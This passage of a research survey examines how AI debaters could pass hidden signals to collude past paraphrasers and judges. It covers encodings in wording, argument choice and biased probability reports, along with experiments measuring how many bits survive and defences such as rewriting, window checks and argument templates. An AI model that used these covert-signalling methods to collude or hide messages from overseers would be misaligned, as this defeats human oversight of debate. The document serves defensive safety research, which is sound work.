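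Roger and Greenblatt tried an extreme version on multiple-choice mathematics questions. They kept only GPT-4's final answer, one of five letters, and had the weaker GPT-3.5 write the reasoning from scratch. At most 2.3 bits could pass from GPT-4 to the reader, but the resulting answers were worse than paraphrases of GPT-4's own reasoning.

### Where cleaning is exact

In some cryptographic schemes, such as ElGamal encryption, an intermediary can remove every hidden bit from a message's random part without changing the official content. To encrypt a message *m* with ElGamal, the sender picks a random number *r* and sends the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ), where g and h are public values in a finite number system. Any *r* works, so a dishonest sender can try different values until the pair contains a signal.

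To remove the signal, the intermediary picks its own random number *s*, then multiplies the first part of the pair by gˢ and the second by hˢ. The result is (gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ), which still decrypts to *m*. The exponents wrap around like hours on a clock, so if every value of *s* is equally likely, every value of *r* + *s* is too, whatever *r* the sender picked. The intermediary has therefore picked at random from all the encryptions of *m*, without needing to read *m*.

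Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, apply this idea to a user whose computer may be compromised. A reverse firewall sits between the computer and the outside world and alters the messages passing through. It must stop the computer from leaking information without breaking the protocol or weakening its security. In their test for leaks, an adversary designs a corrupted version of the computer's program, and a coin flip decides whether that version or an honest one runs behind the firewall. The firewall passes if the adversary can identify which one is running only negligibly better than by guessing. The equivalent for debate would be a rewriter that left Bob unable to tell a signalling Alice from an honest one.

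*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, shelat and Visconti, explicitly addresses collusion. Its motivating example is a government auction of radio spectrum in which bidders had signaled to each other through their bids. Secure protocols can make this worse because they rely on random numbers, and a bidder can hide messages in the choice of those numbers. Earlier researchers had solved the problem with "forced action", in which a participant has only one message at each step that the others will accept. Alwen and colleagues instead send every message through a mediator that adds fresh randomness. These two solutions correspond to standardizing and random paraphrasing, respectively.

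They also point out that a participant can signal by quitting. Choosing which of ten rounds to stop in could carry up to 3.3 bits. A fixed number of turns prevents this, unless a debater can submit an empty message.

*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, a follow-up by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, presents a protocol that keeps its ordinary security even if the mediator is dishonest, although participants may then be able to collude. Debate has no comparable safeguard, so a corrupted rewriter could change the arguments and lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

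Access control encryption also relies on an intermediary, which processes messages without learning their content or who sent them. The receiver gets the full message if the rules allow the sender to contact them, and otherwise gets what looks like an encryption of a random message. Neither outcome suits a debate, where Alice must be able to send Bob her argument and nothing else.

Network security is a closer parallel. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that users find acceptable but destroys covert communication. They distinguish structured carriers, such as internet packets, from unstructured ones, such as images. If a packet's official specification requires receivers to ignore a field, a warden can set that field to zero in every packet without affecting the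 official message. An image has no such specification, so a warden has to add noise and rely on people not noticing it.

Exact rules for a packet cover only the covert channels that the warden knows about. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that automatically adjust to get past new filters. Some network wardens respond by varying their rules over time.

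### What language lacks

These methods work because their designers can state exactly which messages are equivalent, and because a machine can replace any of those messages with a fixed or random equivalent. Neither condition holds for natural language, because whether two sentences are equivalent depends on the reader and the argument. A rewriter therefore has to estimate which sentences are equivalent. If it counts too few, hidden information survives the rewrite, and if it counts too many, the rewrite damages the argument.

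A formal language such as program code helps only partly. Code has precise rules, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two consecutive function calls. A rewriter may flag their order as a possible hidden bit but be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. It may also detect that a large prime number could hide information but lack the capability to generate a replacement.

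Better understanding would not stop every leak, because an argument is itself a message that the debater chooses. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz found this limit in commitment schemes, where a sender fixes a message now and reveals it later. A reverse firewall can protect the message until it is revealed, but it cannot stop a corrupted sender from leaking information to the receiver at that point, because the scheme is meant to deliver a message of the sender's choosing.

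Holland and colleagues imagine a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and selects evidence that also points towards neglected maintenance. A rewriter could standardize every sentence of the argument, but the reader would still see which evidence the debater chose.

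## How much hidden information rewriting removes

A language model that rewrites an argument can only estimate which wordings are equivalent, so researchers have to measure how much hidden information it lets through. They usually plant a known message in a text, rewrite the text and see how much of the message a decoder can still recover. Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing this way in 2023, using single answers from models that are now several generations old. More recent tests have used loan summaries and chains of thought. None of these tests involved debates, so applying their figures to debaters takes some guesswork.

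### Planting a message and trying to recover it

Each of Roger and Greenblatt's trials had four steps:

1. An encoder received a question and a random string of *n* bits, and wrote an answer that hid the string.
2. A rewriter paraphrased the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the code read the rewritten answer and guessed the string.
4. Another model scored the answer before and after rewriting by comparing it with a reference answer.

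The string had to be random so that the decoder could not guess it from the question. The scores ruled out two trivial results: an encoder hiding a great deal in a nonsensical answer, and a rewriter removing every hidden bit by deleting the whole text.

The encoders and decoders were programs that could query language models many times and share secrets in advance. Roger and Greenblatt reasoned that if these programs hid messages at least as well as a model could, the amount of hidden information that survived rewriting would be an upper limit on what a model could get through. Two of the encoders were based on watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly shifting the model's word probabilities. The other four prompted a model to put the message in its opening words, an irrelevant remark, an invented name, or any place it selected.

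The watermarking encoders ran on Llama 2 7B Chat and the others on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting. A rewriter is safer if it is too weak to understand a code and carry it over, so most of the tests with prompted encoders used the stronger GPT-4 as the encoder. The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended, and 254 multiple-choice mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT.

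### Converting recoveries into bits

Roger and Greenblatt counted the fraction *f* of strings that the decoder recovered perfectly. They assumed that whenever it failed, its guess was equally likely to be any of the wrong strings. The capacity is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The first term is the length of the string. The other two terms subtract the randomness that rewriting and decoding add. The guess is right with probability *f*, and otherwise it is one of 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings.

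Suppose the string has 30 bits and the decoder recovers it 5% of the time. The second term is 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 and the third is 0.95 × 30.07 = 28.57, so the capacity is 30 − 0.22 − 28.57, or about 1.2 bits. For long strings, the capacity is close to *fn*, here 1.5 bits, minus a small amount for the uncertainty about whether the string came through intact.

The 1.2-bit average can mislead, because in this example the decoder gets all 30 bits one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The estimate also counts a nearly correct string as a complete failure. If rewriting always flipped exactly one randomly chosen bit out of 30, the decoder would never recover the whole string and the estimate would be practically zero, although about 25 bits would still get through. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula underestimates capacity, but say two other formulas gave similar results.

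Small samples add some uncertainty. A decoder that recovered none of 256 strings could still have a true success rate of about 1.2%, which amounts to a quarter of a bit per 30-bit string. A failed decoding also doesn't prove that the message is gone. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found 168 texts out of 7,200 in which the decoder missed a message that a simple program could extract.

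### What survived paraphrasing

Before rewriting, some encoders hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (KB) of text. Only the encoders that lowered quality the most got more than 1 bit through. The Llama answers contained about 615 bits of entropy per KB, so 3 bits is less than 1% of what the text could in principle carry. Roger and Greenblatt maintain that the limit of 3 bits per KB holds for a fairly strict defence, in which the rewriter also sees the question and an evaluator penalizes answers that look abnormal.

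Some hidden messages survive because the rewriter does not always detect them. Suppose the rewriter and the decoder each detect a message with probability *q*, independently, and the rewriter removes every message it detects. A message gets through if the rewriter misses it and the decoder detects it, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). Roger and Greenblatt therefore estimate the capacity as about *nq*(1 − *q*) bits for an *n*-bit message. This is highest when *q* is one half, where a 30-bit message carries about 7.5 bits on average.

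The two probabilities would probably differ in a debate, because Bob is a copy of Alice and may be better than a weaker rewriter at finding her signals. If Bob notices a message with probability *b* and the rewriter notices it with probability *r*, the estimate becomes *nb*(1 − *r*). With *b* at 90% and *r* at 50%, a 30-bit message would carry about 13.5 bits on average. If Bob never missed a message, the rewriter would have to catch about 97% of them to bring the average below 1 bit. The formula assumes that Bob and the rewriter notice messages independently. If the rewriter noticed every message that Bob noticed, nothing would get through.

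Penalizing suspicious answers helps less if the encoder can predict the penalty. Roger and Greenblatt had one encoder check its own answers for suspicious features and replace any that had them with ordinary answers. It still got an average of 2 bits past the rewriter without being penalized.

The limit of 3 bits per KB could be too high for trained debaters, because the test programs shared their codes in advance, which two models might find hard to do. It could also be too low, because Roger and Greenblatt excluded encoders that exploited a particular rewriter's blind spots, and debate training could teach Alice to exploit them. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting disrupted channels that pairs of models had already established, but that pairs that worked with a rewriter from the start still learned to communicate covertly.

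A newer test with stronger models also found more leakage. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid one random bit in each step of a chain of thought by including or omitting certain marker phrases. The model that wrote the chain then paraphrased it, with instructions to use different words and keep the meaning. Across four open models, the decoder got between 2% and 7% of the bits wrong on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and between 4% and 39% wrong on MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

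If the errors are random and independent, the GPQA chains kept roughly 3 to 5 of the 4 to 6 bits they originally carried. The marker phrases probably survived so well because they had meanings of their own, which an accurate paraphrase would preserve. Signals carried by the kind of reasoning in a step, such as whether it anticipated a possible failure, survived even better.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

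Anwar and colleagues compared how well codes hidden in formatting, wording and content survive rewriting. They used invented loan applications in which the correct decision always depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The financial facts alone pointed to the correct decision about 70% of the time. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries that secretly indicated nationality and, as a separate task, to decide on the loan from the summary. Before rewriting, the model made the correct decision every time with all six codes.

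The original version of the same model rewrote the summaries under two prompts. The mild prompt, adapted from one that Anthropic researchers used on mathematical reasoning, told the model to keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive prompt told it to disrupt any possible code in formatting, word choice or sentence structure while preserving the content. The experiment tested each code against both prompts on 1,000 new summaries.

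The formula 1 − H(*p*) converts the accuracy *p* of the decisions into bits, where H(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The table applies the formula to the results. Each summary originally carried 1 hidden bit.

| Where the code was | Accuracy after mild rewriting | Bits | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 100% | 1.00 | 61% | 0.04 |
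| Formatting: lists | 96% | 0.76 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Wording: choice of word | 84% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.04 |
| Wording: grammatical voice | 50% | 0.00 | 52% | 0.00 |
| Content: topics covered | 100% | 1.00 | 95% | 0.71 |
| Content: slant on the facts | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only the code in grammatical voice. The aggressive one greatly weakened all four codes in formatting and wording, but the decoder still got 95% to 100% of decisions right when the code was in the content. An accurate paraphraser preserves content, including any code hidden in it.

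The conversion assumes that the decoder makes mistakes about English and Welsh applicants equally often. If the two groups are the same size, unequal errors can only make the true figure higher than the formula's. For example, a decoder that is right about every English applicant and half of the Welsh ones has an accuracy of 75%. The formula gives 0.19 bits, but the decisions carry 0.31 bits.

A decoder's answers can still carry information when its accuracy is below 50%. After aggressive rewriting, the decoder was right about only 38% of the summaries that encoded information in word choice, possibly because the rewriter tended to replace one code word with the other. Anyone who knew this could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time, so the table lists 0.04 bits rather than zero.

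Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that this formula tends to show a little leakage even when a channel is completely closed, because accuracy in a finite sample is rarely exactly 50%. Metere instead estimates mutual information by counting every combination of sent and received bits, then correcting for sample size. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone would add an average of 0.0007 bits, so the 0.001 bits behind the entry for 52% accuracy could easily be noise.

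Anwar and colleagues taught the model these codes by training it on explicit examples. They note that a code a model developed on its own might be less distinct and easier to disrupt. But the decoder was trained only on unaltered summaries, and one trained on rewritten summaries might have recovered more of the hidden information.

A reader who knew nothing about the code could reach 70% accuracy from the financial facts alone, which by the same formula is worth 0.12 bits. So most of the 0.17 bits left for the code in lists may have come from those facts, which were never hidden. A fall in accuracy could mean either that the rewriter removed the code or that it damaged the facts.

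### The steganographic gap

To tell these possibilities apart, Anwar and colleagues compare two readers. The receiver knows the code, and the sentinel is equally capable but does not. Each reader performs a task with and without the message, and the difference in score measures how much the message helped. If U is the best expected score a reader can achieve, then

I_receiver = U_receiver(with message) − U_receiver(without message),

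and I_sentinel follows in the same way. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

Suppose the task is to predict whether Alice will expose Bob's error in her next turn. Without her message, Bob and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With it, Bob is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The message raises Bob's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing this gap by Bob's improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.75, meaning three quarters of the benefit was available only to him.

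In the loan experiment, the gap is the receiver's accuracy minus the sentinel's. The table gives this gap in percentage points. A rewriter that removes the code lowers only the receiver's accuracy, so the gap shrinks, whereas deleting the applicant's income lowers both readers' accuracy and leaves the gap about the same.

| Where the code was | Original summaries | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
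|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting: lists | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording: choice of word | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording: grammatical voice | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Content: topics covered | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Content: slant on the facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged some of the facts, but the sentinel's accuracy never changed by more than 2.7 points, so the large falls in the gap came from the receiver losing the code. For lists, the gap fell from 34 points to 8, which supports the suspicion that most of the remaining 74% accuracy came from the financial facts. The gaps for the two content codes barely changed.

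A negative gap means that the receiver did worse than the sentinel. The receiver had learned to rely on the code and made bad decisions without it, while the sentinel kept using the financial facts. The definition requires the receiver to use its best strategy, which would rule out a negative gap, because the receiver could ignore a useless code and read the message as the sentinel does. A negative result therefore shows that one decoder failed, and another might still find hidden information.

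The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. The sentinel was right about only 48% of the summaries with a code in the headings, apparently because their style was unfamiliar. When it first restated each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. Measured against that 65%, the original gap would shrink from 52 points to about 35, and the receiver's 61% accuracy after aggressive rewriting would leave no positive gap.

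A signal can pass even when the gap is zero. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to indicate the loan decision through the positive or negative tone of its summary. The trained model and an untrained version both read the tone with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. In a debate, an overseer could read such a signal, and Bob could too. A designer who wants to prevent collusion therefore has to look at how much Alice's message helps Bob as well as at the gap.

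Measuring the gap also requires choosing the right task. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some chains of thought with a simple cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero for answering the original question, because the numbers were enough, but large for detecting remarks about being under evaluation. Predicting whether the opponent will attack, which seems a natural task for debaters, would miss a signal about something else or one intended for a much later round. A colluding Bob could also do badly on the task on purpose to make the gap look smaller.

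These results make a simpler test for hidden messages less conclusive. The test compares performance with and without paraphrasing. Anthropic has used a version of it to look for encoded reasoning, training one copy of a model on original chains of thought and another on paraphrased ones to see whether the second does worse. If both copies do equally well, either there was no code or the code survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or just damaged the reasoning. The planted-error audit described earlier has the same ambiguity, because a code in the content could keep Bob equally quiet before and after rewriting.

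### How few bits collusion needs

If Alice writes 12 KB (about 2,000 words) in a long debate, a rate of 3 bits per KB would let 36 hidden bits reach Bob. At the entropy of the Llama answers, 36 bits is about 60 characters of ordinary model text. That is too little for a long hidden argument, but collusion may need far less than an argument, as the table shows.

| What Alice needs to tell Bob | Bits | Words needed at 3 bits per KB |
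|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave her error alone | 1 | About 55 |
| Which of 8 steps to leave alone | 3 | About 170 |
| Which of 16 flaws to ignore, and in which of 8 steps | 7 | About 390 |
| The full content of a typical Llama 2 answer | 783 | About 43,500 |

A few bits can also be enough for a short piece of hidden reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to give political opinions that matched the user's. To work out those opinions, it had to calculate an election year from the user's biography. It matched the user 54% of the time when it had to answer directly, and 80% of the time when it could first encode the year in a harmless-looking introduction. There were 18 possible years, so the introduction carried at most 4.2 bits. At 3 bits per KB, that much would fit in about 230 words.

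Capacity is a long-run average, however, and a pact may depend on a single signal arriving in time. Suppose Alice puts the same 30-bit message in every kilobyte, and the rewriter either destroys each copy completely or lets all of it through. At a capacity of 3 bits per KB, each copy has about a 12% chance of surviving. Over 12 kilobytes, Bob would receive at least one intact copy in about 78% of debates. He would still have to recognize it among the garbled copies, but the signal needs far fewer than 30 bits, so Alice could use the rest to mark the message as genuine.

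Bob doesn't need to be certain either. In the earlier example with a shared bonus of 0.4, a signal carrying 0.19 bits could bring him to the 75% threshold for staying silent. A rewriter would have to leak less than 0.016 bits per KB, about 1/190 of the 2023 limit, to keep 12 KB of text below that amount.

Even then, some signals could get through. A channel with a capacity of 0.19 bits could deliver a perfectly clear one-bit signal in 19% of debates and nothing in the others. If the shared bonus were above 0.6, Bob's threshold would drop below 50%, so he would stay silent even without a signal.

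Anwar and colleagues observe that one hidden bit can produce a large steganographic gap if it affects an important decision, while many irrelevant bits may produce none. A limit in bits per KB counts all bits equally. In their loan experiment, the aggressive paraphraser left between 0.71 and 1 bit in each summary when the code was in the content. If a debater's arguments could carry a code equally well, a single message would give Bob several times the information he needed to reach the 75% threshold.

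## Information carried by the choice of arguments

Anwar and colleagues tested content codes, which carry a signal in the meaning of a message. No accurate paraphraser could have removed these codes, because an accurate paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Suppose Alice is attacking a plan that Bob defends, and she has found eight true objections, each strong enough to win. If she and Bob have agreed on a code, she can send 3 bits by choosing which one to raise. In general, a choice among *K* adequate arguments can carry up to log₂ *K* bits through a perfect paraphraser. If Alice raises two of the eight and chooses their order, she has 56 options, or 5.8 bits. Her choice of examples can add more, as in the debate about prime numbers. If the plan also contains ten slips too minor to affect the verdict, she can send another 10 bits by mentioning or ignoring each one.

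The judge can also legitimately draw conclusions from what a debater leaves unchallenged. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters argue about a photograph that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't use his pixel to refute her, the judge can treat this as an admission that she is right. A rewriter can't add an objection that Bob chose not to make.

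The number of arguments that count as adequate depends on how much Alice will lower her chance of winning to send a signal. Holland and colleagues call a strategy task-admissible if its expected success at the official task is at least some level γ. Suppose two of Alice's eight objections would win 70% of the time, two 68% and four 60%. If she uses only the best two, she can send 1 bit and still win 70% of the time. Using the best four equally often gives her 2 bits and a 69% chance of winning. Using all eight equally often gives her 3 bits but a 64.5% chance of winning, so the third bit lowers her chance by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the second.

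To decode the signal, Bob has to know which objections Alice could have raised. If he is a copy of Alice, he would probably find most of the same ones. The weaker judge would not, so it may see nothing odd in her choice.

A choice can reveal information even when nobody intends it to. Holland and colleagues imagine a program that checks entries in a list at random until it finds one that meets some condition. A hidden fact determines whether a quarter or three quarters of the qualifying entries are in the second half of the list. The program always returns a correct answer, and its expected search time is the same either way. But if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the half that the answer comes from carries 0.19 bits of information about the hidden fact. A program that deliberately favoured one half could send a message of its own while still giving only correct answers.

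### Debate with cross-examination

Holland and colleagues measure this kind of leak by treating the transcript of a debate as a communication channel. They define disclosure as the mutual information between a hidden fact and everything the judge sees, beyond what the question reveals. They calculate it for debate with cross-examination, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

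The design is for long tasks that would take too many human judgements to check in full. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice works through the review in small steps, some of which need judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Each step is one round:

1. Alice reports the probability that the step comes out as "yes". She might report a 3/4 chance that a human would call the study flawed.
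2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part.
3. The step counts as "yes" if the result is no higher than the probability Alice reported.
4. Bob accepts the report or disputes it, which ends the debate.

If Bob disputes a report, the judge collects new human judgements on that step alone. Alice loses if her report was off by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the final step decides the debate. Cross-examination means questioning copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

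The number *d* depends on how sensitive the task is to small errors. A task satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant *K* if changing the probabilities of individual steps by at most *e* changes the probability of the final answer by at most *Ke*. The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

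Alice can't signal through the random number as long as at least one of the two numbers used to generate it is truly random. But she can signal through her reports, because the judge would accept any value close enough to the truth.

### How small biases add up

Holland and colleagues analyse a strategy in which Alice wants to reveal a hidden bit. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small bias *D* if the bit is 1 or subtracts it if the bit is 0.

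If *D* is below 1/(16*d*) and Bob is honest, this barely affects the verdict. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the task itself ends in "yes". If that probability is 80%, she wins between 78.7% and 81.3% of the time. Larger biases are riskier for her. At a bias of 1/(2*d*), Bob would dispute her first report about half the time, and she would almost always lose the dispute.

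Meanwhile, the disclosure over *T* rounds grows at least in proportion to

min(1, *D*²*T*).

This assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the judge is unsure of the hidden bit beforehand. The bias *D* is squared because the signal has to be distinguishable from random variation. Over *T* rounds, the bias changes the expected number of "yes" outcomes by *DT*, while random variation in that number grows in proportion to √*T*. The signal becomes clear once *DT* is about as large as √*T*, meaning *D*²*T* is about 1.

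That takes a very long debate. With *K* = 1, *D* must be below 1/2400, so *D*²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. Doubling *K* halves the permitted bias and quadruples the number of rounds needed.

The theorem hides constant factors and gives only a lower bound, so a good deal of information could leak earlier. Suppose every step has an honest probability near 50%, and the judge knows these probabilities. A standard approximation then suggests the judge could guess the bit correctly 75% of the time after about 655,000 rounds, and 98% after 5.8 million. Even 655,000 rounds is far more than any debate in ordinary prose would have. For such debates, the theorem mainly shows that accurate reports and a correct verdict don't prevent a leak.

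Bob would learn the bit much sooner, because he reads the reported probabilities, while the judge sees only the outcome of each step unless there is a dispute. Suppose Alice bases each estimate on 1,000 samples, so that an honest report is always a multiple of 0.001. She could add 0.0004 to encode a 1 or subtract 0.0004 to encode a 0, so an estimate of 0.731 would become 0.7314 or 0.7306. Holland and colleagues prove that one such report can reveal the bit completely, and they apply this result to reports that the judge sees after a dispute. If Bob knew the code, he could read the bit in the first round. The actual protocol uses millions of samples per estimate, so Alice would have to encode the bit in later decimal places.

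A colluding Bob would also stop disputing reports, so Alice could use larger biases. With *K* = 1, a bias of 0.01 would change the probability of the verdict by at most one percentage point, and *D*²*T* would reach 1 after only 10,000 rounds.

### Checking for persistent bias

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues give Bob a second kind of challenge, in which he can claim that Alice's last *W* reports were biased in the same direction, even if none was wrong enough to dispute alone. The judge resamples all *W* steps and averages the signed differences from Alice's reports. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, but a constant bias stays the same size. Holland and colleagues reject rewarding Alice for accuracy as a general solution, because what she gains from the signal could outweigh the reward.

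The check catches a constant bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. An Alice with such a bias wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. To catch biases as small as 1/(16*d*), the window length *W* must be at least 256 rounds.

A window of 256 only reaches the top of the range in which the bias barely affects the verdict, so Alice could use a slightly smaller bias and a slightly longer debate. With *K* = 1 and a window of 10,000 rounds, she would have to keep her bias below 1/15,000, and *D*²*T* would not reach 1 for 225 million rounds. If the window covered the whole debate, *D*²*T* could not exceed 1/22,500.

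Longer windows make more work for the judge. With the constants in the proof, a challenge over 256 rounds takes at least 11 billion samples, each of which may be a human judgement. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but the number would still grow slightly faster than the window's length.

The check also detects only bias in one direction. To send a 1, Alice could add *D* in odd rounds and subtract it in even rounds, and do the reverse to send a 0. The differences would nearly cancel in every window, but a reader who knew the pattern would learn as much as before. Bob also has to issue the challenge, so the check offers no protection if he is receiving the signal. The designer would have to run it independently on a sample of debates.

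### Limiting the choice

The window check works for numbers because the judge can sample the true value, but there is no true value to sample for Alice's decision to attack step 3 instead of step 5. To limit that choice, a designer has to change which arguments the debaters may make or who chooses them.

The program running the debate could require each debater to submit several arguments and then forward one at random, but the choice of arguments can still carry information. If Alice has eight adequate arguments and must submit four, she and Bob can divide the eight into two groups in advance. She submits the group that stands for her bit, and Bob can read the bit from whichever argument the program forwards. With *K* adequate arguments and *m* submitted, Alice can send up to log₂(*K*/*m*) bits, which falls to zero only if she must submit all *K*.

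Random selection also removes much of what makes debate useful. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 74.4% when an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels. It rose to 88.9% when the liar also had to name a digit in advance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges became more accurate when each debater generated several arguments and used the most persuasive one.

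A judge can learn from the arguments a debater leaves out. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) models a debate about five facts, each of which favours one of two sides. The side favoured by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts but may cite only those that favour their own side, and the judge hears just two facts in total. Under the best rules, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. If the first debater cites fact 1, the second wins only by citing fact 2. By citing anything else, the second debater in effect admits that fact 2 favours the first.

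The table gives the expected number of wrong verdicts across the 32 possible combinations of facts. The last row is calculated from the same model. When the facts cited are chosen at random, the judge hears one fact for each side and can only guess, except in the two combinations where one side has nothing to cite.

| How the two facts are chosen | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater cites a fact and the other replies, under the best rules | 3 |
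| One debater cites both, under the best rules | 4 |
| Both debaters cite a fact at the same time, under the best rules | 5 |
| Each debater cites the first available fact in a fixed order | 7 |
| The program draws one fact for each side at random | 15 |

A fixed order looks like a better compromise than random selection. The first debater goes down an agreed list and cites the first fact in its favour, and the second continues from there. If both follow this rule, the facts determine what they cite, so their choices can't carry a code. A debater who skips a favourable fact to send a signal risks losing, because the judge will count that fact for the other side. With honest debaters, the fixed order leads to seven wrong verdicts instead of three. It is also hard to apply to debates in prose, because nobody has a complete list of the possible arguments to put in order.

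A designer can more easily fix the order of a debater's points. Five points can appear in 120 orders, so fixing the order removes up to 6.9 bits. But order affects judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models as judges of legal disputes and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the decision in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. A fixed order could therefore favour one side every time. Having the program pick a new random order for each debate would remove the signal just as well and spread any advantage evenly. Neither method suits a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

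Random selection makes more sense for choosing which claim to contest. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob draws one at random. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her and counts 66 in her favour. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of those 66 must be mistakes, so a random draw has at least a 25% chance of exposing her. Bob could send up to 6 bits by choosing freely among the 66 papers, but he could send none through a random draw. The program would have to make the draw, because a colluding Bob could choose a paper himself and pretend the choice was random.

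These rules put honest debaters on both sides at a disadvantage. Even if Bob knows which paper is wrong, he can't point to it. If the argument has three levels and his chance of getting closer to the error is one in four at each, he catches it in 1 debate out of 64 on average, so he needs many repetitions. Alice can't rely on a narrow majority. If she truthfully says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, Bob can win by showing that a single mistake would overturn her claim.

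An argument template can rule out whole types of argument. Zhou and May tested a similar restriction on a code that depended on whether a reasoning step anticipated a possible failure. When they told the paraphraser to remove every mention of possible failures, the decoder's accuracy at recovering messages fell by 58 to 72 percentage points. This defense requires knowing or guessing which type of remark carries the code, and it can remove warnings that an argument may fail, which judges often need. There is little evidence about templates from debates, because 99.3% of the multi-agent designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed use ordinary language.

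A template could also require Bob to answer every claim, so that he couldn't signal by choosing which ones to ignore. But Irving and colleagues deliberately let a debater win by refuting a single point, and an honest Bob who had to answer everything would have less space to explain the one flaw that matters.

Numerical reports are easier to restrict. Rounding Alice's probabilities to three decimal places would destroy the code in which 0.7314 means 1 and 0.7306 means 0, but it would not stop the slower leak to the judge. If the honest probabilities are spread evenly between the rounded values, a bias of *D* still moves the average report by *D*. Coarser rounding could make an honest Alice lose the debate. With *K* = 1, rounding to the nearest whole per cent could move her report by half a percentage point, which is three times the error that the judge tolerates.

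Debates in prose don't need such a strict tolerance, so they can use coarser numbers. A debater who states its confidence as a whole percentage has 101 options, which can carry 6.7 bits. A five-level scale cuts this to 2.3 bits, but an honest debater could not tell the judge whether it was 85% or 99% sure.

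## What rewriting costs the argument

A five-level confidence scale deliberately limits how precisely an honest debater can state its confidence. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, but in practice rewriters change facts, drop conditions and make figures less precise, and a judge who reads only the rewritten text can't tell.

### What a rewritten message has to keep

Fidelity is how far a rewritten argument keeps the facts, logic and force of the original. A rewriter can make a fact wrong by changing a number or its unit, or break a proof by dropping "above 2" from "every prime above 2 is odd". Changing even one word of a quotation makes it inaccurate, and the program running the debate may check it against the source. Force is harder to define, but a rewriter can keep every fact in a critique and still weaken it by putting the decisive one in the middle of a long paragraph.

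Damage to an argument matters most when it changes the verdict, and accuracy alone doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose a judge decides 80 of 100 debates correctly with the original wording and 80 with the rewritten wording. The rewriter may have changed no verdicts, or it may have made ten correct verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts correct. An experimenter should therefore also count how many individual verdicts changed, and compare that number with how many change when the judge votes again on the same text.

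### Errors in the loan summaries

The most detailed check of fidelity comes from the loan experiment. For each of their two paraphrasers, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 original summaries with the rewritten versions, looking for changed, added or missing information. The mild paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. The aggressive one did worst, at 76%, on summaries with a code in the choice between "employment" and "job". The same model had also rewritten the summaries, so it may have overlooked mistakes it was prone to make.

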